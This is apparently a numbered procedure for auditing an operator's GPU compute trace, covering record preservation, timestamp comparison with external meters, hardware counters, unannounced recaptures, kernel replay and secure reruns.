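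1. **Preserve the records.** Take a cryptographic fingerprint of the original trace and save the probe, meter and tap recordings. Require the operator to keep the weights, inputs, code and compiler records for that period.
2. **Check the file.** Look for broken links, impossible speeds, dropped records and known profiler bugs.
3. **Compare the times with the outside recordings.** If events disagree throughout the capture, the trace may be old or invented. A single unexplained dip or burst suggests that something is missing. Without a measured error rate for this comparison, a mismatch justifies further checks but not an accusation.
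4. **Compare the trace with the hardware counters.** Treat unsigned counters only as a way to find discrepancies.
5. **Take another capture without warning.** Choose the same GPU and include a timed challenge. An honest fault may not recur, and the operator has less time to prepare a false record.
6. **Replay the doubtful kernels.** This can settle a dispute about speed or shape without revealing the model's weights.
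7. **Rerun sampled steps in a secure cluster.** If the results match but some GPU time or current remains unexplained, count the whole period as unverified and ask the operator what else was running.
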